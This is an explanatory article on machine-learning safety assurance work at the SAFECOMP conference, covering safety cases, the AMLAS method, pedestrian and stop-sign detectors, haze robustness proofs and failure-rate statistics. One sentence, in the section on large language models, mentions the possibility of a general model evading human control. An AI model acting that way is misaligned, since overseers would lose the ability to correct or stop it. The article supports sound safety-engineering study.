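# Machine learning assurance and autonomy in the SAFECOMP main conference

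## What the SAFECOMP main track is and what a safety case contains

SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security, is a yearly European meeting about computer systems whose failure can hurt people. Its older subjects include railway signalling, avionics, medical devices and industrial control. Since about 2018 it has also published papers on cars, drones, robots and clinical software that depend on machine learning, and on how to justify trusting them.

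The reliability, safety and security committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS TC7) started SAFECOMP in 1979. The conference has taken place every year since 1985, according to *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings of the 2024 meeting in Florence. KTH (2025), the Stockholm university that hosted the 2025 conference, says the first meeting was in Stuttgart and puts attendance in 2025 at around 200 people from more than 20 countries.

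The week opens with a day of parallel workshops. The main track follows, with three days of refereed papers and keynotes. It runs one session at a time, so everyone can hear every paper. In 2024 at least three reviewers read each submission, and they knew the authors' names but remained anonymous themselves. The programme committee then chose the final list of papers at a joint meeting.

The conference's acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2018 to 19% in 2025. The committee accepted 20 of 63 submissions in 2018, according to SafeComp's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), and 24 of 93 in 2022, according to the summary of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2022). It accepted 19 of 80 in 2024 and, according to the description of *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2025), 15 of 79 in 2025. Acceptance means that a few specialists found a paper sound and worth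 half an hour of conference time, not that any regulator has approved the system it describes.

Main-track and workshop papers appear in separate volumes of Springer's series *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*. The volumes have nearly identical titles and usually consecutive numbers, such as 12234 for the 2020 conference and 12235 for its workshops. Well-known work is easily credited to the wrong venue. *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues, 2020), from the German institute fortiss, appeared in the workshop volume, though fortiss lists it under the conference's own proceedings. The University of York issued AMLAS, its method for building the safety case of a learned component, as its own guidance (*AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components*, 2021), not as a SAFECOMP paper.

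### Machine learning in the programme

In 2018 machine learning had no session of its own, and a paper by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton on validating a learned driving function appeared in a session on autonomous driving and safety analysis. The special theme in 2019 was "Safety and security of autonomous systems", according to SafeComp's *Conference Programme* (2019). The online 2020 meeting had two full sessions on "Assurance of Learning-enabled Systems", with six papers in all, as SafeComp's *Program* (2020) shows. The 2021 proceedings opened with a group of papers headed "Machine Learning Safety Assurance", according to the contents list in the dblp computer science bibliography's *40th SAFECOMP 2021* (2021).

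Later editors sorted the papers differently. The 2024 volume has sections on automated driving and on autonomous systems. The 2025 volume has a section on machine learning and large language models, but two of that section's three papers treat the models as tools for safety engineers, to help write assurance cases or to imitate hardware faults. SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) includes a session on "Safety of AI-Based Systems".

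Session headings are a loose guide, so the table below counts individual papers. A paper counts if its title shows that the thing to be made safe is a learned model, an AI system, or an automated vehicle, drone or robot. A paper that only uses machine learning as an engineering tool, for example to order test cases, does not count.

| Year | Main-track papers | On machine learning or autonomy | Share |
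|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| 2021 | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| 2024 | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| 2025 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 2026 | 23 | 8 | 35% |

Some papers are hard to classify by title. Ashmore and Sharp's 2020 paper on computing hardware has "AI-Enabling" in its title in SafeComp's *Accepted papers* (2020), but only "Off-the-Shelf, Complex" in the final programme. Including it would bring the 2020 count to eight. A 2024 paper on changes to "advanced automotive systems" and a 2025 paper on SOTIF, the car industry's term for hazards that arise although no part has broken, would each add one to their year's count. The count excludes position papers. The 2026 programme had 30 of them, in three half-hour sessions of ten, or about three minutes each.

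Machine learning assurance and autonomy are the subject of 34 of the 103 papers over the five years, about a third, but the share does not rise steadily. There are so few papers each year that adding or removing two can change the share by ten percentage points. The share was high in 2021 probably because York hosted the conference that year. The University of York (2020) had announced its theme as safe interaction with robotic and autonomous systems, and the general chair, John McDermid, also directed York's research programme on the subject.

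That programme, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), ran from 2018 to 2023 with £12 million from the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. It funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*.

York authors had at least one main-track paper on learning or autonomy every year from 2019 to 2024. The first two, in 2019 and 2020, were on medical diagnosis and pedestrian detection. Two papers in 2021 covered image classifiers and robots that work beside people. The 2022 paper, on decision-making in autonomous systems, comes first in dblp's contents list, *41st SAFECOMP 2022* (2022). The 2023 list on researchr, another bibliography site, has two, on runtime monitoring and clinical decision support. The 2024 paper was about a survey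 drone. Even if AAIP had funded all eight, they would be about one in twenty of the programme's papers, so the main track shows only a small part of York's work.

None of these authors appears in the 2025 list on rankdblp. The only one in the 2026 list is Benjamin Lesage, a co-author of the 2021 robot paper, who now writes with Claire Pagetti of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and others. York's only visible participant in the 2026 main track is Simon Burton, who chaired the session on AI-based systems.

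AAIP's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is a £10 million partnership between the same two backers, each of which has a page titled *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. The University of York's page describes the partnership, and the university announced the launch in April 2024, with McDermid as director. Lloyd's Register Foundation's page describes the centre as a continuation of the 2018 partnership under a new name.

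### The safety case

Much of this work, especially York's, concerns safety cases, which safety engineers were writing long before they worked with neural networks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The definition is limited to acceptable safety because nobody can show, for example, that a vehicle will never hit anyone. Engineers instead argue that the remaining risk is tolerable for that use and environment. Assurance is the justified confidence that a good safety case should produce.

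Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which each shape has a fixed meaning. An invented example is a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around hospital grounds and uses a camera and a neural network to detect people in its path. A small part of its safety case might contain these elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 (the main claim) | Rectangle | The risk of the shuttle striking a pedestrian is acceptably low |
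| Context | Rounded box | The hospital's loop road, in daylight, without fog or snow, at 15 km/h or less |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each step from seeing a person to standing still |
| Goal 2 (sub-claim) | Rectangle | The detector reports a person in the path at least 10 m ahead, and misses no more than 1 in 10,000 |
| Solution 2 (evidence) | Circle | Detector results on recorded encounters that played no part in training |
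| Goal 3 (sub-claim) | Rectangle | Once the detector reports a person, the shuttle stops within 5 m |
| Solution 3 (evidence) | Circle | Records of brake tests with a full load on a wet road |
| Goal 4 (sub-claim) | Rectangle with a diamond below | The shuttle stops by itself when fog or snow sets in |

Arrows run from the main claim through the strategy to the sub-claims, and from each sub-claim to its evidence. The diamond under Goal 4 means that nobody has supported that claim yet.

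The figures in the sub-claims come from the shuttle's speed, reaction time and braking, and they turn a broad claim about injury into a measurable requirement on the detector. At 15 km/h the shuttle covers about 4.2 m a second. If it needs half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 2.1 m before braking and 2.9 m while braking, 5 m in all. A warning at 10 m therefore leaves a 5 m margin.

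The evidence for Goal 2 has to meet that demand. Suppose the detector misses nobody in 30,000 independent test encounters. A detector that missed 1 person in 10,000 would pass such a test only about one time in twenty, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is roughly 0.05. The developers can then claim the target rate with 95% confidence, provided that the encounters are independent and resemble those on the hospital road. A hundred frames of one visitor crossing the road are closer to one encounter than to a hundred. Drawing the argument in GSN doesn't show that these assumptions hold, but it makes the link between evidence and claim explicit, so reviewers can challenge it.

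The context box holds the operational design domain (ODD), which is the places, weather, light and traffic in which the designers intend an automated system to work. Every claim below the box depends on it. If fog takes the shuttle outside the domain, the safety case no longer applies, even though nothing has refuted it. That is why somebody has to finish Goal 4. Narrowing the domain makes the safety case easier to argue but the shuttle less useful.

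The detector is the shuttle's ML component, the part whose behaviour comes from data. It cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. Missing a pedestrian matters far more when the shuttle is moving than when it is parked, so engineers have to base the component's requirements on the hazards of the whole vehicle.

Much of the hospital argument would also suit a tram or a warehouse truck. An argument pattern is a template for this shared structure, with blanks for the details: *this component* meets *this performance requirement* within *this operational design domain*. Teams that use a pattern don't have to invent the structure again and are less likely to forget a claim. But a pattern supplies no evidence, so a team can fill in every blank and still have a weak case.

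### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

The shuttle's brake controller is ordinary software, and engineers know how to assure it. They write down what it must do, derive a design and code from those requirements, and test each requirement. They can then trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace each line of code back to its requirement. A reviewer who suspects that something was left out can check the specification.

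The detector has no such specification because nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like, which is why developers use machine learning. A large collection of labelled pictures takes the place of the specification, so a gap in the pictures amounts to a missing requirement. If, for example, nobody filmed a wheelchair user from behind, reviewers won't find that gap by reading; someone has to think of wheelchair users and count them in the pictures. The safety case must therefore also include an argument about the data that addresses where the pictures came from, how people labelled them, and how much of the operational design domain they cover.

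Code coverage also loses most of its value for neural networks. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, because untested branches may contain mistakes. A stricter version used in aviation requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, and generating such tests efficiently was still a main-track topic in 2018. A neural network's program contains few such decisions. It multiplies inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, in much the same way for every image. A test with one photograph of an empty road can run nearly all of the code, so high coverage is almost no evidence that the shuttle will detect a child.

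The stored numbers determine whether a detector is good or useless. In a paper in the 2024 volume edited by Ceccarelli and colleagues, Juan Carlos Ruiz and co-authors count 45,379 of them in LeNet-5, a very small network by present standards, and 6,624,904 in GoogLeNet. A reviewer cannot check these like lines of code, because no single number stands for "person" or "wheelchair". Repairs are awkward for the same reason. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can correct a line and retest whatever depends on it, but retraining a network can change millions of numbers at once. The new network may miss people the old one found, so the developers have to gather the evidence for Goal 2 again.

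*Engineering Safe Machine Learning for Automated Driving Systems* (Frtunikj and Fürst, 2019) says that a learned function that performs safety tasks must pass strict assessment before it reaches production cars. But ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for functional safety, "does not reason about ML", as Wozniak and colleagues wrote in 2020. Developers therefore had to produce a safety argument without guidance from the standard on what it should contain for a learned component.

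Some older safety methods still apply to neural networks, because the program that runs the network can contain ordinary bugs and memory faults can flip bits in the stored numbers. Ruiz and co-authors protect against memory faults with conventional error-correcting codes, which they store in bits that hardly affect the network's accuracy or that have the same value in every stored number. This protection keeps the network computing what it was trained to compute, but it does not help when the trained network fails to recognise a pedestrian while every part of the computer is working correctly.

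## Worked safety arguments for machine learning components

A study that reports how well a neural network performs contains a mostly unwritten safety argument. *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) makes explicit the argument in a published study of retinal scans. One network learned from 877 hand-segmented images to turn a scan into a map of the eye's tissues, and another learned from 14,884 labelled tissue maps to make a diagnosis. The implicit argument is roughly that the system did well on test scans, so it will do well in a clinic.

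Picardi and colleagues listed six matters that the performance figures do not justify, and their pattern attaches a separate confidence argument to each. A confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting one link in the main argument, and keeping it separate leaves the main argument short enough to read. In GSN, a small square on the link, called an assurance claim point, marks where the confidence argument attaches. In the hospital shuttle's safety case, a square between Goal 2 and its test results could mark an argument for why the recorded encounters count as independent. For the retinal scans, a sceptical doctor might ask whether a second specialist would have drawn the same boundaries on the 877 images, or whether the patients resemble those at another hospital.

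### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Unlike the retinal argument, which started from a finished study, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) started from a hazard. The team, from York and the car supplier Bosch, began with a rule for the whole vehicle: it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The rule would be the same for a car without machine learning. The operational design domain is UK roads in daylight and variable weather, and the team assumed that people cross only at the crossing. A camera sends 30 images a second to a neural network, which draws a box around each person it finds.

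The team derived three performance requirements for this detector:

- When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it. "Close" means within a metre, and the car treats anyone that close as about to cross.
- The detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than 1 frame in 5. Limited computing power may cause some misses, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.
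- The detector must place each person within 50 cm of their true position. The team judged this a sufficient margin but gave no calculation for it.

Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that the car needs around 50 m to stop, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions of a 60 km/h starting speed and comfortable braking of about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. At that rate the car stops in three seconds. Its average speed while braking is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, so it travels 25 m. They may have multiplied the three seconds by the starting speed instead of the average, which gives 50 m. The extra 25 m could also be a margin, enough for 1.5 seconds of thinking time at 60 km/h, but they don't mention one. The longer distance is the cautious choice for the pedestrian, but it makes detection much harder, because a person looks half as tall at 50 m as at 25 m.

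The team then turned these demands into 14 requirements on the data, grouped under four properties: relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They traced each requirement back to the crossing. For instance, labelled boxes must contain the whole pedestrian, because a box that cuts off an arm could make a position error of more than 50 cm look acceptable. The boxes must also be no more than 10% larger than necessary. Otherwise labellers could satisfy the previous requirement with enormous boxes, and the car would treat free road as occupied.

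The team then checked these requirements against JAAD, a public collection of video filmed from inside cars during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe.

| Requirement on the data | What the team found in JAAD | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Types of crossing found in the UK | Some similar types, such as zebra crossings, but no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights) | Not met |
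| Types of pedestrian found in the UK | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, too little ethnic variety, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets | Not met |
| Images like those from the car's own camera | Compatible resolution | Met |
| Camera in a similar position | Just below the mirror instead of just above it | Met |
| Enough variety of weather, light and people | Rain and snow, but no fog or sunset, and nobody running | Not met in full |
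| Enough variety of distance, out to 50 m | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car | Not met |
| Partly hidden pedestrians | Some, behind gates or other cars | Unclear; artificial masking could add more |
| Effects of sensor faults | None | Not met |
| Accurate labels | No account of how anyone checked the boxes | Unknown |
| Balanced numbers of each kind of example | Too little information about the numbers | Unknown |

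The team had expected a public dataset to fall short, and the exercise gave them a list of what to collect. However, they seem to have been lenient in deciding that JAAD met the camera requirement. They had justified the requirement by pointing out that lenses differ in distortion and colour error, yet they accepted JAAD on resolution alone. Later in the paper they note that its makers used consumer video cameras rather than the sensors usual in autonomous vehicles.

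### What the miss rates measure

The team also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate. Any detector reports a person only when its confidence passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, so the miss rate depends on how many false alarms per image the designer will accept. The log-average miss rate sums up that trade-off in one number by averaging the miss rate over a range of false-alarm levels. For all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall it was 29.03%. Results by size varied enormously:

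| Height in the image (pixels) | Fully visible | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 31.03% |

Gauerhof and colleagues don't convert metres into pixels, so the table cannot show how well the detector performs at 50 m. If a pedestrian were 60 pixels tall at 50 m, she would be 120 pixels tall at 25 m, and the miss rate for her size group would drop from about 47% to 8%. The unexplained factor of two in the stopping distance could therefore decide whether this detector looks hopeless or promising.

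The log-average rate of 46.78% doesn't show whether the detector stays within the permitted 1 frame in 5, or 20%, because it covers many thresholds and a car would run at only one. At that threshold the detector might miss more people or fewer.

The rate also pools separate images, whereas the 1-in-5 rule is about one person over successive frames. A detector could miss 20% of appearances by missing each of five people in every fifth frame, or by always detecting four of them and never the fifth. Only in the second case would the vehicle drive at someone it had never detected. The rule's wording is also somewhat unclear. If it applies to every run of five frames, a detector whose misses were random and averaged 20% would still break it in about a quarter of runs. JAAD's labels follow each person from frame to frame, so a proper test is possible, but the team had no software pipeline for it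 and left it to future work.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker. The images come from five locations, and most of the videos come from one of them. Fully visible pedestrians in the smallest group were easier to detect in snowy scenes, with a miss rate of 39.30%, but the snow was always on the ground, never falling. With so few locations, the difference may be due more to the street than to the snow. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that they cannot assess whether the detector would work elsewhere.

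### The six stages of AMLAS

The crossing example covered requirements, data and training, and left verification and deployment for later. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for all of these stages. A later journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the method with a stop sign detector.

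| Stage | What the team does | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the component, the system around it and the operating environment | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into measurable performance and robustness, then checks the translation by expert review or simulation | Machine learning safety requirements and validation results |
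| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, with a log of how the team made them |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and chooses one | The model, internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model, independently of its developers, on data they have not used; sometimes adds a mathematical proof | Verification results and a justification of the data |
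| 6. Deployment | Checks the real hardware and software, tests the integrated component and plans monitoring | A log of assumptions, a validation report and integration test results |

Each stage also has an argument pattern, which the team fills in with that stage's products. The six completed patterns together form a safety case for the component. The arguments about data and learning attach to assurance claim points, which Picardi and colleagues used in 2019.

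In the stop-sign example, stage 1 sets three requirements. The detector must find a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. Stage 2 condenses these into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, between 0 and 1, combines the share of real signs that the detector finds, the share of its reports that are correct, and how well its boxes overlap the labelled ones. The detector must also maintain this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

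The translation does not guarantee that a detector stays within the stage 1 limit on misses. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm can score 0.90, yet it misses one frame in ten, twice what stage 1 allows. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that the chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements. To do so here, the team would have to raise the threshold or set a separate limit on misses.

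The later stages deal with more practical problems. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that UK roads don't have. Heavy rain is scarce in the data, so they add synthetic images. For verification they collect hard cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light, because this set is meant to expose faults and needn't be balanced. They also use a tool called DeepCert to find how much simulated fog lowers the detector's score below 0.90. The published curve is an illustration, not a measurement of a working detector. At deployment, a lighter software library stores the network's numbers less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware.

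Work at any stage can send a team back to an earlier one. If the detector fails in thick fog at stage 5, the team may need to revise the robustness requirements from stage 2 and collect more foggy images under stage 3. This can happen even after deployment. Clinical use of software that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed that it had classified a cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. This was a new hazard, so the software's AMLAS safety case had to be revisited from stage 1.

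### Uses and lessons

Paterson and colleagues describe three applications besides the prostate software. Festor and co-workers applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Stages 1 and 2 were the hardest, because intensive care is so uncertain that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together. Borg and co-workers built a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. They too stressed the importance of context and requirements, and found that simulation helped. Hawkins and co-workers took a wildfire alert system through all six stages and organised the argument around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm.

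*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) examined AMLAS for healthcare, where regulators had designed their frameworks for software that follows explicit rules. The team came from NHS Digital, two companies and York. AMLAS has also informed guidance for defence and the car industry.

Paterson and colleagues mainly conclude that machine learning teams tend to ask whether the technology is safe, when they should ask about the ward or vehicle where it will be used. They say that published studies of AMLAS show "some evidence of applicability", which is a fair description. The studies show that teams can follow the method and produce an argument, but not that the resulting systems hurt fewer people. Hawkins is also an author of AMLAS, so the independent work by Borg's team is stronger evidence than another York example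 would be. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge three open questions: how to set precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid in use.

### Where AMLAS stops

AMLAS covers one component at a time, which is not enough to show that a whole system is safe. For example, at 30 frames a second, a stop-sign detector that reported a false sign in just under 1% of frames would do so about every three seconds. Whether the car then brakes unnecessarily depends on how the next component combines the frames, which a safety case for the detector alone does not cover. Paterson and colleagues therefore tell users to combine AMLAS with methods for the whole system, such as York's companion guidance for autonomous systems (SACE) or the car industry's SOTIF standard (ISO 21448).

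The method is also mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. At least one published application, to the AI Clinician, falls outside this main scope because the system used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Paterson and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the extensions they have yet to work out.

Large language models are outside the scope too. Stage 1 depends on a specific use and setting, and developers train a general-purpose model before either is settled. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" safety for the older kind of assessment, which examines a system in its context of use. "Upstream" safety concerns the general model, for example whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli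 and Morgan (2025) warn that general-purpose AI can be too complex for established assurance methods, which are bounded by a specific context.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between York and Jaguar Land Rover, appraises recent schemes for using language models in vehicle control. It finds that they face significant challenges in real-time, safety-critical work.

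*Five Measures to Counter Obscure Hazardous Failure Conditions in Foundation Model Systems*, by Geissler, Jiru and colleagues, brought the same subject to the SAFECOMP main track in 2026. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks; language models are the best-known kind. The conference programme lists the paper under hazard analysis and risk assessment rather than under the safety of AI-based systems. That placement makes sense under AMLAS, whose opening argument assumes that engineers have identified the right safety requirements for the component before stage 1 begins. That assumption is doubtful if the conditions that lead to a dangerous failure are obscure.

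### Complete patterns and weak evidence

Patterns could make weak safety cases harder to spot, because a diagram with every blank filled looks finished even when its evidence is poor. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, but they argue that an explicit pattern is safer than copying from an old safety case because it marks the parts that a team must fill in or develop for the new system. The pattern also has places for assumptions and for the reasons why each piece of evidence is good enough.

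This deals better with careless copying than with weak evidence, because GSN has no symbol to distinguish a poor justification from a good one. AMLAS acknowledges that a team may need confidence arguments for the documents that describe the system and its environment, but it leaves these arguments out of the stage 1 diagram to keep it clear, even though every later claim depends on those documents. Quantifying confidence is one possible remedy, but it has its own difficulties.

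The crossing example provides the better defence. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote down what the data had to contain, and so found that JAAD had no fog, no pelican crossings and hardly any distant pedestrians. Writing it down also exposed their weakest step, which was to accept JAAD's images because the resolution was compatible. An engineer who knows cameras can object that lenses differ, but could not have done so if they had published only the miss rate of 29.03%.

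## Experiments, proofs and statistics about learned models

The JAAD dataset contained no fog, so the pedestrian detector's miss rates could not be used to predict its performance in fog. Filming every kind of bad weather is slow. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead simulated haze in clear photographs and searched for the level of haze at which a network's output changes.

### Haze, blur and proof

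Most earlier proofs about neural networks concerned tiny pixel changes that an attacker might make. Haze can alter every pixel by a large amount, so those proofs rarely cover it. The DeepCert tool handles haze, blur and changes in contrast. It works on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture but don't have to locate it.

1. An engineer writes the change as a formula with a strength between 0 and 1. For haze, each new pixel is (1 − strength) × old pixel + strength × haze colour. At 0 the picture is unchanged, and at 1 it is a solid block of colour.
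2. The tool applies the formula to a labelled picture and checks whether the network still gives the right label.
3. It then narrows down the strength at which the label goes wrong. If the network fails at 0.5, the tool tries 0.25; if the network succeeds there, it tries 0.375. It stops when the gap between a right and a wrong answer is under 0.002.
4. After doing this for every picture and every network, it plots accuracy against strength. It also produces the pictures that caused errors, so an engineer can judge whether such haze occurs on real roads.

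This procedure checks only some haze strengths. For a proof, DeepCert uses the solver Marabou to search for any strength from 0 to a chosen limit at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The search is feasible because the simpler networks are built from straight-line pieces and the haze formula is also a straight line. If Marabou proves that no such strength exists, the network labels that picture correctly at every haze strength up to the limit.

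Paterson, Wu and colleagues trained six networks on 11,220 small pictures of German speed-limit signs. On clear test pictures, the four simpler networks were right 82% to 87% of the time, and the two convolutional networks, a design suited to images, were right 98.8% and 98.4% of the time. The better convolutional network fell behind the other once the haze strength passed about 0.7. The best of the simpler networks lost its lead over the other three with even a little haze. The researchers suggest that a system with a haze sensor could switch between networks, though the sensor and the switch would also need assurance.

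Haze seemed to have almost no effect on how well the two convolutional networks recognised the 50 km/h sign, but only because both label a solid block of haze colour as a 50 km/h sign. They are therefore correct whenever the hidden sign is a 50 km/h sign. The same answer could be dangerous on a 30 km/h street.

The team ran Marabou on 30 pictures of 70 km/h signs with the two simplest networks, 1A and 1B. Proof and testing gave the same haze limit every time. The results also show why a proof about small pixel changes is a poor predictor of how much haze a network tolerates. In this selection, a higher number means the network tolerated more.

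| Picture | Pixel change tolerated, 1A | Pixel change tolerated, 1B | Haze tolerated, 1A | Haze tolerated, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On pictures 4 and 52, network 1B tolerates larger pixel changes but less haze. (The paper's text describes picture 52 the other way round, which doesn't fit its own numbers.)

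Proof and testing disagreed once, on a picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Testing put the picture's haze limit at 0.365, but Marabou found that the network already mislabelled the truck as a car at 0.0723. The label was still wrong at 0.15, correct at 0.18, and wrong again at 0.365, where the network labelled the truck a bird. The halving search would have found an error at 0.5 and the correct label at 0.25, so it would never have tested haze levels below 0.25.

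That is a good argument for proof, but the proofs cover only the weakest networks in each study. The network that misclassified the truck was right on 49% of clear CIFAR-10 pictures, against 85% for the best network. The proofs also assume equally thick haze everywhere, whereas real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. A haze strength of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any stated visibility in metres, so a team would have to relate the scale to the weather in its operational design domain.

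All these networks are tiny by present standards, and the accuracy figures are outdated. Later research, such as *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which cites DeepCert, addressed a wider class of changes.

### Failure-free tests

Even a proof about one photograph does not show how often the network will be wrong in use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, measure this as the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to respond. They add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong, taking those probabilities from the operational profile, which describes how often each input arises in use.

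The hospital shuttle's figure of 30,000 encounters without a miss comes from a general formula. A system with failure rate p completes n independent demands without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers need 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,995 failure-free demands. A single failure raises the total to about 4,740.

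This calculation leaves out everything the developers knew before testing. Bayesian inference would include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate is, and few developers could justify one. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000". The method then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

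For that kind of statement the worst case is easy to write down. Let c be the prior confidence that the rate is at most q, and let p be the rate that the developers want to claim. The worst case has a rate of exactly q if the developers are right and just above p if they are wrong, because a rate just above p is the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. After n failure-free demands, confidence in the claim is at least

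c(1 − q)ⁿ / [c(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

With q at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, the number of demands needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on c.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The requirement rises above 2,995 when prior evidence is weak, because the method takes the developers' doubts into account. Strong prior evidence can remove the need for testing altogether, so a reviewer should check closely where the 90% or 95% came from.

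Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come partly from robustness proofs. In their example, the inputs lie along a line, and a proof covers a short stretch around each known input. If all inputs are equally likely and the proofs cover 99% of the line, the failure rate is at most 1%. The developers reduce their confidence to allow for bugs in the proof tool or neighbouring inputs that should have had different labels. But a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers instead of one, and small regions around the known pictures cover almost none of the possible inputs. The paper contains no case study, and it lists the link between development work and failure rates as an open problem.

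The calculations also assume that the network stays fixed, that the operational profile never changes and that demands are independent. Zhao and colleagues think that dependence between demands matters little when failures are rare, though they want more research on it. A change of environment is more serious. Suppose the hospital tests its shuttle in summer, when the detector misses 1 person in 2,000. The shuttle has about a 22% chance of passing 2,995 encounters without a miss. In winter, when people wear hoods and heavy coats, the detector misses 1 in 100. If a fifth of the year's encounters happen in winter, the overall rate is 2.4 in 1,000, more than twice the claimed limit. More summer tests wouldn't reveal this, and neither would prior evidence if the developers also trained and checked the network on summer pictures.

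A failure rate also counts all errors equally, although missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than raising a false alarm. *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-"sub"optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk* (Salako, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studies yes-or-no classifiers whose errors differ in severity. Designers can combine several such classifiers, and in theory there is a best rule for turning their answers into one. If a missed pneumonia is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, answering "pneumonia" whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, minimizes the expected harm.

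In practice, designers have to estimate that probability from a sample. Suppose the classifiers gave a particular combination of answers for only ten patients, none of whom had pneumonia. At 95% confidence, the true rate among such patients could still be as high as 26%, so the designers can't tell whether it is above or below 5%. Salako and colleagues developed ways to estimate how far a combined classifier may fall short of the best one, and applied them to pneumonia diagnosis and to defects in concrete. The training sample, the validation sample and the relative severity of errors all limited how well the combinations worked and how confident anyone could be in them. "Smoothed" combinations consistently had the lowest risk and the tightest bounds, especially when one kind of error was much more serious than the other. Smoothing usually means pulling estimates based on few cases towards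 less extreme values, which would help most where a decision depends on a handful of patients.

### Missing patients and generated code

Larger samples don't help if some patients are missing from all of them. Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, studied this problem in a system that predicts whether a person with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of hypertension, for instance over the next six months. A false "low" could leave someone untreated and at risk of a stroke or heart attack, while a false "high" could lead to unnecessary drugs, whose side effects are occasionally severe.

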